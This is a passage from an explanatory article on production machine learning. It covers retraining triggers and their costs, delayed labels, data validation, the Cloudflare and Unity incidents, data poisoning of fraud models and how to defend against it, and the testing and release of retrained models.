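ε = √[ ln(4n/δ) ÷ 2m ], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

A person chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 results in each of the two parts of the window, their error rates must differ by about 12 percentage points before ADWIN reports a change. With 10,000 results in each part, a difference of about four points is enough. While performance is stable, the window gets longer and the method becomes more sensitive. After a change, ADWIN discards the old results so that they no longer affect the average. The efficient version saves memory by storing results in groups, and it tests only the splits between groups.

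The bound limits false alarms about changes in the error rate, but it doesn't account for the cost of retraining or how much a new model would help.

### A schedule against two reactive triggers

Dasari compared these triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a model predicted labels for a stream of examples and received the correct label immediately after each prediction. One policy retrained on a schedule, and another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, and a baseline never retrained.

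Dasari used synthetic streams of 10,000 examples and streams of 50,000 from real records of network traffic (LUFlow) and loans (LendingClub). Halfway through each stream, the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly, changed gradually, or began to alternate between two states. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the main experiments, a new model took 11 to 520 steps to arrive, with one example per step. Until then, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

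The table gives average accuracy after the change on the synthetic data, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat both reactive policies by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift, and these leads remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reactive policies did better only under recurring drift, where the error threshold's lead of 4.1 points could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.14). On the loan data, the schedule led under all three kinds of drift. On the network data, averaged over the kinds of drift, the schedule reached 84% accuracy, the error threshold 76% and ADWIN 71%, while a model that never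 retrained fell to 29%. The differences on these real datasets are less certain because each dataset provided only three versions of the stream.

The reactive policies lost because they used their retraining budgets poorly. With short delays and a fixed model, the error threshold used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The normal error rate was 23.8% and the threshold was 27%, but chance alone typically moves the rate measured over 200 predictions by about three points either way, so the trigger was bound to fire on noise. Dasari had tuned it to give at most one false alarm, but settings that rarely fired on one random stream fired repeatedly on another.

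ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, even with a fixed model whose errors were visibly rising. Dasari lists a window size of 500. If that was a maximum, the two halves held 250 results each, and under the published bound ADWIN would need a jump of about 23 points between them to detect drift. The gradual change raised the error rate by roughly 26 points over 1,000 steps, or about seven points from one half to the next, so ADWIN would have missed it. A longer window might well have caught it. This is an inference from the listed settings, but it suggests that the result reflects this configuration more than ADWIN in general.

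The error threshold worked better when new models took longer to arrive. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy rose from 49% with short delays to 72% with long ones, which is about as good as the schedule. The system could not start another run while it waited for a new model, so some of the budget was left for later. A minimum gap between runs, like the cool-down period in an autoscaler, would probably have much the same effect without delaying new models. Dasari did not test one, although he suggests combining a schedule with extra runs when drift appears.

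Delays can also make a system miss scheduled retraining runs. With a budget of 20 runs, the system was due to retrain every 500 steps, but at the longest of the main delays each new model took 520 steps. It therefore skipped every other run and used only about half its budget. By the same logic, a nightly job that takes 30 hours to train and deploy a model will run every second night.

With online learning, the choice of policy made no practical difference, and all three policies finished within about 1.3 points of never retraining. On the loan data, never retraining was nominally better than retraining on a schedule, because each full retraining used a small set of recent examples and briefly discarded what the model had learned earlier.

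Dasari screened out the fraud data before the 3,933 runs. Only 3.5% of the transactions in that data were fraudulent, which made the errors very uneven over time, and in 51 of 54 trial settings ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift point.

This single-author preprint tests only a linear model with immediate labels. Its fixed retraining budget also favours the schedule, because the change always comes at the midpoint, when the schedule still has about half its retrainings left. Early false alarms would do less harm to a team whose budget renews every month. I would not take the study as proof that schedules are better in general, but it is a good reason to make a schedule the default and use a reactive trigger only if it does better on the team's own data.

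### Retraining as a cost decision

A drift detector responds in the same way whether a new model costs ten dollars or ten thousand. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, start from the costs instead. They add the cost of all the retrainings to the cost of all the model's errors and look for the sequence of decisions with the lowest total. The key quantity is a ratio:

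α = c ÷ (e × N)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions in a period. Suppose a fraud team spends $2,000 on each new version, handles 10,000 payments a week and loses $10 per error. Then α is 2,000 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 0.02. Retraining pays if the resulting reductions in the weekly error rate add up to more than 0.02. A model that makes half a percentage point fewer errors saves $500 a week, so it has to keep that advantage for more than four weeks to save more than the $2,000 spent on it.

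The ratio also limits how many retrainings can be worthwhile. If using one more period of data changes the error rate by at most L, then the best plan for T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 12 weeks, L = 0.001 and α = 0.02, the limit is seven. If each retraining cost ten times as much, the formula would give a negative number, so the best plan would be not to retrain at all during the 12 weeks.

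The decision depends on future error rates, including those of a model that doesn't exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast these rates with a simple regression on how earlier models performed as they aged. Their method, UPF, treats each forecast as a range of possible values. It compares a pessimistic estimate (the 95th percentile) of the total cost of retraining now with the same estimate for keeping the current model, and picks the option with the lower estimate.

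In tests on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven. An earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better on flight delays. Some of UPF's leads were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a set of online reviews. The gap was larger on wildlife photographs, where UPF's cost was 3.05 and the next best method's was 3.74.

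On the electricity price data, when the penalty for retraining was high (α = 0.9), the best plan in hindsight was not to retrain at all, and UPF retrained 0.1 times on average. When the penalty was low (α = 0.1), the best plan averaged 5.6 retrainings and UPF averaged 2.5. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, averaged one in both cases. UPF therefore adjusted to the penalty, but it retrained too rarely when the penalty was low, and its average accuracy was 75%, compared with 83% for the best plan.

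Retraining too rarely can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Sadeghian and colleagues compared their system, which chooses between retraining, alerting and rollback, with a simpler rule that weighs cost before retraining. The simpler rule did better on 10 of 13 data streams when retraining costs were low. At the highest simulated cost, it almost stopped retraining on two streams, and accuracy fell to 0.43 and 0.25.

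Software can also learn from experience when to retrain. The agent in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and learns which action works best in which circumstances. After each batch of 200 flights, it either waits or updates a model that predicts delays. It scores each action by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, so it sometimes tries the action whose reward is less certain. The reward rises with the model's F1 score and falls with computing time. It also includes a penalty for every update and a small bonus for waiting when drift is low.

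The agent updated the model after 1.6% of batches and reached an F1 of 0.21. Updating after every tenth batch gave an F1 of 0.17, and updating when drift passed a threshold gave 0.15. The agent also used 88% less computing time than the fixed schedule, although this saved only about two seconds over the whole run.

These numbers are much less impressive than they look because the underlying model barely worked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and punctual flights, was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were delayed, so labelling every flight "delayed" would give an F1 of about 0.30, well above the agent's. The experiment shows that a bandit can learn to update rarely, but it provides little evidence about whether one can keep a useful model accurate.

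In the same work, changing the agent's reward from F1 to accuracy increased the number of updates from 8 to 169 and lowered its F1 from 0.23 to 0.18. Most flights are punctual, so accuracy mainly measures performance on punctual flights. The software chose when to make each update, but the number of updates depended heavily on which reward a person had chosen.

### When the labels arrive late

Every method that relies on the model's errors works less well when labels arrive late, including ADWIN on an error stream, UPF's forecasts and the bandit's reward. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe lenders who predict which customers will default within 12 months. A lender that expects five defaults among 100 new customers has to wait a year to compare that figure with the result, so banks monitor their models' inputs in the meantime.

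Labels for card fraud arrive sooner, but the same problem remains. Suppose fraudsters change their methods on 1 June, and nearly all chargebacks arrive within 30 days of a payment. A trigger that needs one full week of labelled payments can't fire until about 8 July. By then, labels are complete only for payments made up to about 8 June, so the new model can learn from only a week of the new fraud. That fraud is more than a month old by the time the model goes into service.

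A retraining trigger that uses only the labels received so far is faster but biased. Suppose the model caught 60 of last week's 100 frauds, which investigators quickly confirmed, and missed 40, of which only 10 have led to a chargeback so far. The measured recall is 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Missed frauds take the longest to show up, so the most recent performance looks best even if the model is failing. Checking a random sample by hand doesn't help much, since a sample of 2,000 payments would contain about two frauds.

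In Dasari's results, reactive triggers did better only under recurring drift, because they fired soon after each switch. Late labels could also remove this advantage. If labels take as long to arrive as each state lasts, the trigger will fire when the earlier state has already returned. Dasari expects delays to make all reactive policies worse, but did not test this. The flight-delay agent was tested with label delays of up to ten batches, and its F1 did not fall, but its model was so close to guessing that it had little performance to lose.

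When labels are late, scheduled retraining still runs on time but has to use older examples. Drift statistics are available immediately, but they can't show whether the model is wrong. A fraud team could reasonably retrain on a schedule and use a drift alarm to prompt a person to investigate. *SmartMLOps Studio* (Jin, Su and Zhu, 2025) describes a prototype that automates more of the process. It flags a model for retraining when the PSI passes 0.25. A second rule, based on the fall in performance, starts the run, and the prototype then deploys the new version without manual intervention. With slow labels, that second rule would rely on old or incomplete evidence.

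### What people still set

Even when the trigger is automated, people still have to choose its threshold, and thresholds tuned on one kind of data tend not to work well on another. In the flight-delay work, a drift threshold tuned on flights did not work reliably on electricity prices without retuning. A team can test a threshold by replaying last year's logged data, counting how often the trigger would have fired and checking whether a model trained on each of those dates would have done better. The replay should release each label on the date it arrived, or the trigger will appear to react faster than it does.

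People also have to estimate how much each kind of error costs. Regol and colleagues' experiments count every error equally, which would be wrong for card fraud. A missed fraud might cost the company $200, while a wrongly refused purchase might lose it $5 in profit and annoy a customer. Their formula can use different costs, but someone has to supply them, and the finance and customer-service departments may disagree about the cost of annoying a customer. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, because Regol and colleagues found that a wrong value of α did not greatly affect their method's performance.

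The cost of retraining depends partly on human review. Of the $2,000 in the earlier example, perhaps $500 pays for computing and $1,500 for the staff who test and examine the new version. If the team drops the review, α falls from 0.02 to 0.005, and a half-point improvement pays for itself in one week instead of four. Retraining much more often then appears worthwhile, but the calculation omits the harm the reviewers were preventing. Regol and colleagues include the risk of deploying a new model among the costs of retraining, so a team that removes the review should add the expected cost of a bad release to c. That cost is much harder to estimate than a computing bill, but if the team leaves it at zero, the formula will overstate how often to release a new model.

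## What happens when the new data are wrong?

The change in the data that fires a retraining trigger may come from a change in the world or from a fault, like the broken currency converter in the earlier example. Retraining may be the right response to a change in the world, but a fault requires stopping the pipeline and repairing the source.

Many of the signals that a pipeline can measure have both kinds of explanation:

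| What the monitor shows | Possible change in the world | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are much larger | Holiday shopping | Yen recorded as dollars |
| More payments have no country | A new payment method that hides it | A broken field in the checkout form |
| Half as many payments are labelled as fraud | Thieves have moved to another company | An incomplete file of chargebacks |

Determining whether new data are wrong often requires information that is not in the data. For example, a program with access only to the payment data cannot check whether the payments team changed the checkout form that morning, but an engineer can ask the team.

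Faulty training data can worsen a model's predictions twice, first while the fault lasts and again after it is fixed. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where pipelines retrain models every few hours or days. In the paper's example, audio stops working in a new release of the Facebook app, so sound-related features are wrong for everyone who has updated. The model that ranks the news feed makes worse predictions, and the pipeline retrains it on the wrong features. When engineers fix the audio, the features return to normal, but the model has adapted to the broken ones, so its predictions get worse again.

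A pipeline usually tests a new model by checking how well it predicts a held-back part of the latest data. If a bug in an app has corrupted the data, the model still passes, because the held-back part comes from the same app. Fixing such a bug at Meta often takes longer than the gap between two retraining runs.

### Checking data before training

Automatic data validation is the gate that checks each batch before training. The simplest checks compare every record with a schema, a list of the columns a dataset should have and the values each may contain. A schema for the fraud model might require:

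- an amount above zero and below $10,000, never blank
- a country from a list of two-letter codes
- a known kind of shop, blank in at most 1% of payments
- a time since the card's last use of zero or more

Other checks compare properties of the whole batch, such as its number of rows or average payment, with those of past batches. If one of two daily files goes missing, every remaining payment may be valid, but the batch will have half its usual size.

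Breck and colleagues introduced Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool for such checks, in 2019. Its principles come from database research, according to *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024). The tool drafts a schema from earlier data, a person approves it, and the tool compares each new batch with it. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that when a batch violates the schema, the user decides whether to fix the data or update the schema. For example, if the tool detects an unfamiliar country code, a person works out whether the company has started selling in a new country or a form is broken.

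Schema checks miss wrong values that fall within their limits. If currency conversion fails, the pipeline might record a 1,500-yen lunch, which costs about $10, as $1,500. A schema with a $10,000 limit would accept that record. A $1,000 limit would catch it, but would also flag valid purchases such as expensive laptops.

Automated data checks can also raise false alarms. *Auto-Validate* (2021) tested the rules suggested by two tools, unedited, on Microsoft's production data. Google's tool raised false alarms on over 90% of the columns that contained text, and Amazon's Deequ on over 20%. For example, a rule that allows only the dates in March's data will reject the first of April. Both tools suggest rules for engineers to inspect, so these figures suggest what to expect if a team accepts the rules unread, rather than after careful review.

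### Why engineers at Meta silenced the alarms

Meta's schema checks did not reliably catch the faults that harmed its models, so engineers added an alarm that went off when the share of records with a value for some feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. Some engineers got better results by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

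The number of features makes it hard to monitor for bad data. Meta's models can have tens of thousands of them. If each feature caused a false alarm on only one day in 1,000, a model with 20,000 features would produce an average of 20 false alarms a day.

Many alarms about real faults are also useless. If an unimportant feature goes blank, the model's accuracy usually stays the same, so there is little reason to block retraining. Blocking also leaves an increasingly outdated model in service. Meta wanted an alarm only when a fault would make the retrained model worse.

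Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Summarise each day's data with six statistics per feature, including its mean, its number of distinct values and the share of records that have a value.
2. Express each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average.
3. Group the features that usually move together, and average their deviations.
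4. Compare today's averages with those of individual earlier days, and raise an alarm if they differ greatly even from the most similar ones.

The second step allows for features that normally vary. If 98% of records usually have a value and the standard deviation is one percentage point, a fall to 90% is eight standard deviations. For a feature whose standard deviation is eight points, the same fall is one standard deviation. An app may record separately whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so grouping prevents one event from causing hundreds of alarms. The last step lets the method match a Sunday with earlier Sundays instead of treating every weekend as a fault.

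The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each with about a month of data and at least 20,000 features. They set each method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured its precision, the share of alarms that were correct. On average, GATE's precision was 2.1 times that of an earlier automatic method. The ratio was 2.9 on the dataset with fewer failures and 1.3 on the other.

These results rest on very few events. In the first dataset, about five to ten days (17% to 33%) counted as failures, depending on the severity threshold. A 2.1-fold improvement in precision can still leave many false alarms. If precision rose from 30% to 63%, more than a third of the alarms would be wrong.

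The test did not measure whether GATE can distinguish a broken data source from a change in the world. A day counted as a failure if the model's errors rose, its probabilities became less reliable or users clicked much less than usual. Any of these could happen because users had changed their behaviour. The alarm therefore identifies days worth investigating, but an engineer still has to find the cause.

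GATE can help with that search. In one incident at Meta, a drop in a model's performance had gone unexplained for several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic. When the engineers looked at the most unusual group of features, they saw that many of the names concerned audio and realised that the bug involved sound.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

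Faults in automatically generated data can also break a model that nobody has retrained. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program, and website owners can use the score to block bots. A feature file lists the traits the model uses as inputs. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, so the system can respond quickly to new attacks. That makes 288 files a day, too many for a person to approve one by one.

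According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began with a change to database permissions. The query that built the feature file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. It had previously returned one set of columns, but after the change it also had access to the underlying tables, so it returned duplicates.

The model used about 60 features. The software that read the file reserved memory for 200 in advance, and the new file went over that limit. The software then crashed instead of rejecting the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, although a rise from 60 to over 200 would be more than a tripling. Its account doesn't explain the difference.)

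Visitors saw error pages on websites that used the newer version of Cloudflare's software. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. Without the error pages, this second failure could have been much harder to notice, because a wrong score looks like ordinary output.

The fault was also intermittent. Engineers were updating the database in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it failed, recovered and failed again. The team suspected an attack, especially as Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

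| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers changed the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic began to fail (elsewhere Cloudflare gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected the problem, and people began investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypassed the fault for two affected services |
| 13:37 | The team was confident that the feature file was the trigger and worked on restoring an earlier version |
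| 14:24 | People stopped the automatic creation and deployment of new files and confirmed that an old one worked |
| 14:30 | A correct file was in place across the network, and most services recovered |
| 17:06 | All services were back to normal |

The fault in this incident was in an input that the pipeline published automatically. No model was retrained, so a better rule for when to retrain, or a stricter test of new models, would not have prevented it. Teams need to validate every file a model depends on in service, as well as its training data.

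A simple automated check would probably have been enough. It could have compared each file with the previous one, found the duplicate names or the jump in the number of rows, and kept the old file in use. As a similar first remedy, Cloudflare is applying the same checks to files it generates itself as to files from users. It is also adding more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network, preventing error reports from overwhelming its machines, and reviewing how each module of its traffic software behaves when something goes wrong.

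An off switch helps only once someone has found the cause, which took more than two hours in this incident. Stopping the files took another 47 minutes.

### Unity's bad training data

Cloudflare restored most services within six minutes of stopping the bad files. Recovery takes much longer when the bad data have gone into training. Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to decide how much to bid for each advertising slot (*Story Stocks*, 2022).

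In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello said that a fault in the platform had made the tool less accurate. He also said that the company had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. Unity, he said, had "built more for growth and less for resiliency".

Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, 60% of it in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covers both problems and the delay to new products while staff made repairs, so the bad data alone must have cost less. GamesBeat's *Unity stock tanks 28% as outlook falls short of expectations* (2022) reported that the company cut the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.49 billion to about $1.39 billion. In the following quarter, the division that includes advertising earned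 13% less than a year earlier, according to Unity (2022).

The recovery took so long partly because Unity had to rebuild the data, train and improve the models on it, and then wait for advertisers to increase their spending. Returning to an older model might have helped in the meantime, but the next version would still have needed clean data. A team can prepare for bad data by keeping dated copies of its training data and recording who supplied each row. It can then remove one customer's rows and retrain.

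Unity said it was introducing monitoring, alert and recovery systems. It described the customer's data only as "bad", so it isn't clear whether a schema check would have stopped them.

### Deliberate poisoning

In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples so that the next model makes mistakes that benefit them. The attacker may not need to break into the company's computers, because many pipelines collect their data from the public. For example, some labels used to train card-fraud models come from customers' disputes, and a customer can falsely report a purchase as fraud.

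Suppose a dishonest shop wants to harm a competitor that accounts for 2,000 of the million payments in the next training set. Normally about two of those 2,000 would be fraudulent. If the shop's accomplices make 200 of the purchases and falsely dispute them all, the competitor's apparent fraud rate rises to about 10%. The retrained model may then refuse payments from the competitor's honest customers. The fraud rate across the whole dataset rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%, which a check on the overall rate would probably not flag.

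Attackers can also teach a model to miss fraud. A gang might make many small purchases of one kind with stolen cards, expecting that most owners won't notice. If nobody disputes the payments, the pipeline labels them legitimate and the next model learns that this kind of purchase is safe.

Continuous training gives an attacker repeated chances. The attacker can wait for the next version of the model, see which payments now go through and adjust. An attacker can also avoid detection by making changes slowly. If a check compares each week with the one before and allows a change of 30%, an attacker who raises a quantity by 20% a week will double it in four weeks without failing the check.

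An experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues suggests how well a change designed to avoid detection can work. Their data filter looks for blanks, values that stop changing, and unusual averages or jumps. It caught 99.9% of the affected records when they replaced values with random ones from the same range, but only 0.5% when they changed the units in some records and added a few blanks, staying below the filter's thresholds. They were simulating an accident and knew exactly how the filter worked. A real attacker might not know this, but one who can test many changes could learn a good deal about it.

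A team can partly protect its model from an attacker who plants false training examples. It can limit how many examples come from any one customer or shop. It can also test each new model on a fixed set of payments whose labels its own investigators have confirmed. An attacker can't add to this set, but it becomes outdated as fraud changes. If the team discovers an attack and has recorded where each example came from, it can remove the attacker's examples and retrain.

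### Retrain, alert or roll back

The framework that Sadeghian and colleagues propose treats retraining as only one of four possible actions:

| Action | When the system takes it |
|---|---|
| Continue | There is no sign of trouble |
| Retrain | All three gates pass |
| Alert | There are signs of trouble, but at least one gate fails |
| Roll back | A retrained model does badly in its live trial, or the incoming data turn out to be corrupt during the trial |

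The gates are the three retraining conditions given earlier: drift has been reported, there are enough labels, and the model has got worse. In the experiments, at least 70% of the labels for the new training data had to be available, and the current model's accuracy had to have fallen by at least five percentage points.

These gates can't distinguish drift from a fault, because accuracy falls in both cases. The data filter is meant to tell them apart. It needs no labels, so it can react at once, and it keeps suspicious records away from the drift detector. If corrupt data cause a rollback, the system does not retrain until 200 records in a row look clean or a time limit expires.

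The researchers tested the framework on eight real data streams and five streams to which they had added drift or faults. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. The table shows the average scores on a stream of 539,383 flight records when one retraining lowers the score as much as one wrong prediction. The fault is the subtle one that the filter missed.

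| Policy | No added fault | Subtle fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 289,503 | 291,741 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 324,869 | 324,879 |
| Retrain whenever the detector fires | 330,968 | 327,337 |
| Full framework | 302,233 | 301,518 |

The framework was meant to limit the damage from corrupt data, but both simple retraining policies performed much better. In 22 of 30 runs, its rollbacks came after the fault began. The performance gap was just as large on the original data, so most of it can't be due to the fault. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that the framework trained on fewer examples because it didn't wait for all the labels. Their decision-tree model also performed poorly on the flight data.

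Scheduled retraining scored almost exactly the same with and without the fault, probably because the fault never ended once it started. A model retrained on broken inputs may work reasonably well while the inputs stay broken. In Meta's audio example, performance dropped a second time when engineers fixed the bug, but the flight stream had no such repair.

Another stream contained a temporary fault followed by a real change. Out of about 31,000 points, the framework scored 207 more than retraining whenever the detector fired, but 387 fewer than retraining on a schedule. With a different type of model, even its small lead over retraining when the detector fired disappeared.

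Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that the framework would do best overall, but when retraining took so few resources, it didn't clearly beat all its main rivals on any of the 13 streams. Removing the live trial, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 streams, because the trial had rejected many models that would have helped.

The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat never retraining and both simple retraining policies over a range of retraining costs. Expressed as the number of errors that would cost as much as one retraining, the ranges were roughly 41 to 1,013; 146 to 1,706; 162 to 1,984; and 237 to 961. If a new fraud model costs $2,000 and each error costs $10, one retraining costs as much as 200 errors, which falls within three of the four ranges. The other nine streams had either no such range or none that was consistent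 across runs. A team would have to test the framework on its own data before assuming that it saves money.

### Does alerting a person help?

These experiments cannot show whether alerts help, because nobody responded to them. One policy only sent alerts, so it made the same predictions as a model that was never retrained and scored slightly lower because of the penalty for alerts. The researchers cancelled a planned comparison of the full framework with and without alerts because their software could remove the penalty for an alert but not its other effects on the system.

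Across 30 runs on a stream with one abrupt change, the framework retrained a total of 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for the policy that retrained whenever the detector fired. But the gates caused this reduction, and they would have done so even if the system had sent no alerts.

On the streams with drift, the framework sent an average of about 25 to 49 alerts per 100,000 records. At that rate, a fraud team with 10,000 payments a week would receive between two and five alerts a week. Each alert costs $100 (5% of a $2,000 retraining), so people responding to the alerts would have to prevent an average of ten $10 errors per alert to cover the cost. That seems achievable if some alerts reveal a broken currency converter, but not if nearly all of them are false.

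Meta's experience suggests that engineers stop responding when too many alarms are false, but can find a fault quickly when an alarm identifies the right group of features. At Cloudflare, people were investigating within minutes of the first errors, but the intermittent fault misled them for about two hours. Neither case compares results with and without an alert. A direct test could give engineers past alerts, some caused by real drift and some by broken sources, and measure whether they choose the right response more often than an automatic rule does.

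## How is a retrained model tested and released without a person?

Suppose a fraud team's pipeline starts on Monday night, the week's payments pass the data checks, and a new version of the model is ready by morning. At level 1 and above on Google Cloud's scale, software decides whether to put this version into service. It tests the version on stored payments, then on live ones, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

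An ordinary software test compares a program's output with an answer the programmer already knows. This is harder with a trained model because its behaviour is difficult to specify in advance. Breck, Cai and colleagues make this point in a list of 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from production systems at Google. Release tests mostly check whether the new version does about as well as the one in service.

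| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The new version scores stored payments that it did not see in training | A badly trained model | Faults that affect the training and test data alike |
| Comparison with the current model | Both versions score the same payments | A sudden drop in quality | A slow decline over many versions |
| Results by subgroup | Software calculates a separate score for each country, for example | Harm to one group that the average hides | Harm to very small groups, or to groups nobody listed |
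| Shadow deployment | The new version scores live payments, but the service ignores its scores | Crashes, slow responses, unexpected live inputs | The effect of its decisions on customers |
| Canary release | The new version decides a small share of live payments | Large harms that appear quickly | Small or delayed harms |
| Full release | The new version decides every payment | Faults that appear only under full traffic | Anything the team doesn't monitor |
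| Automatic rollback | An alarm sends traffic back to the old version | Whatever the alarm measures | Everything else |

### Tests on stored payments

A held-out test needs a pass mark. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, explains that a team can't set one before training a model, because it doesn't yet know what score is achievable.

The test also needs enough examples of the rare event. If a set of 100,000 payments contains about 100 frauds, missing one more would break a rule that allows recall to fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Google suggests fixing the random starting values and averaging several runs, although some variation may remain.

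Google Cloud recommends checking that a model performs consistently across segments of the data, such as customers' regions. Suppose 5% of payments come from Portugal, and the old version makes errors on 1% of payments both there and elsewhere. The new version makes errors on 2% of Portuguese payments and 0.9% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.955%, so it passes a test of the average even though it makes twice as many mistakes on Portuguese payments.

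Testing every subgroup produces false alarms. If a team tests 50 countries and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 2.5 countries will fail by chance. Requiring stronger evidence before failing a country reduces the false alarms but misses more real harm, especially in countries with few payments. Somebody also has to choose the groups, because a breakdown by country won't show that the model has started refusing payments from people who recently moved house.

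A version can pass all these tests and still fail in the live service, for example because it needs a software library that the server doesn't have. Google recommends first loading each version in an isolated copy of the server. Google Cloud also recommends sending known inputs to the prediction service and checking the response, which can reveal that the new version requires different inputs from the old one. It recommends a load test as well, to measure how many requests the service can handle and how quickly it responds.

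### A decline that passes every weekly test

A gate that compares each version with the one before it usually has some tolerance, because two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose the gate accepts any version that scores at most 0.2 points below the current one, and the team releases a version every week. If each version uses the full allowance, the loss over a year is:

52 × 0.2 = 10.4 points

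A model that caught 85% of fraud at the start of the year would catch 74.6% at the end, even though all 52 versions would have passed their tests.

A steady decline from version to version is the worst case, and it requires a steady cause, such as a feature that becomes slightly less informative each week. If the differences between versions were random, gains would offset many of the losses.

Google recommends comparing a retrained model with the previous version, which catches a sudden fault, and also with a fixed threshold, which catches a slow decline. If the fraud team required a recall of at least 84%, the model in the example would pass for five weeks and fail in the sixth.

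A fixed threshold can block useful updates when the task gets harder. If fraudsters improve their methods, even the best possible version might catch only 80% of recent fraud. If the threshold is higher than that, the gate would reject every new version and leave an older, probably worse one in service.

The team can also keep one approved version as a fixed reference model and run it on every new test set. If the fraud gets harder to detect, both the reference and the new version will score lower, so the comparison remains fair. The team might require every new version to score no more than one point below the reference.

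The reference model also becomes outdated. By autumn, January's version might do so badly on new kinds of fraud that almost any newly trained model would beat it. The team therefore has to replace it occasionally, and each replacement allows some further decline. With a one-point allowance and a new reference every quarter, the model could lose up to four points in a year, which is still much less than 10.4. Someone should check how far quality has fallen before each replacement.

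### How a test set wears out

Testing every version on the same payments makes the scores easy to compare, but the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Part of each score is luck, so a pipeline that keeps the best-scoring version tends to select for luck as well as quality.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 frauds and the model's true recall is 60%. Chance typically moves the measured recall up or down by about half a point. Over a year, the pipeline trains 52 equally good versions and releases one only if it beats the highest score so far. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 52 will score about 61.1%, so the team will see measured recall rise over the year even though true recall is still 60%.

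Versions trained with the same recipe tend to make the same mistakes, so the false gain would usually be smaller. But a program that tunes the model by trying hundreds of settings against the same test set would make that set unreliable much sooner.

People can also make a test set less reliable by using its results to change the model. A data scientist might notice that the model misses fraud at hotels in the test set, add a feature for hotels and get a better score. Some of the improvement will carry over to new payments, but some may apply only to the hotel payments in the test set.

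The test payments can even end up in the training data. If the test set comes from January and the next training run uses the past 12 months of payments, the pipeline has to leave out the test payments. Otherwise, the model may partly memorise the answers.

To limit the wear from repeated use, a team can replace the test payments regularly and keep a second set that it uses only a few times a year. If scores rise on the first set but not on the second, the improvement is probably not real. Google advises updating the test data when they no longer resemble live data, and requiring the model to meet the same threshold on the new set. The team can also run a fixed reference model on the new payments to keep comparisons consistent.

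### Shadow deployment

Stored data can differ from the data a live service receives. For example, a card's stored history might be complete, while the live service has not yet received payments from the last few minutes. A shadow deployment runs the new version on live data without letting it affect customers.

Some faults show up before any labels arrive. If the current version refuses 0.5% of payments and the new one would refuse 5%, something is probably wrong. The team can also check whether the new version responds in time, but must pay for the machines to run both versions.

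The labels that do arrive are biased by the current version's decisions. If the current version refuses a payment, there will be no chargeback to show whether the payment was fraudulent, so the team can't tell whether the new version would have been right to approve it. A shadow deployment also can't show how customers or fraudsters would respond to the new version's decisions.

### Why a short canary release misses small harms

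A canary release limits the damage from a bad version, but it also limits the evidence.

Suppose the current version makes errors on 1.0% of cases and the new one on 1.1%. To tell them apart, a team needs to decide how often it will accept a wrong conclusion. By convention, it might accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For two groups of equal size, called arms, the number of cases in each arm is approximately:

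n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

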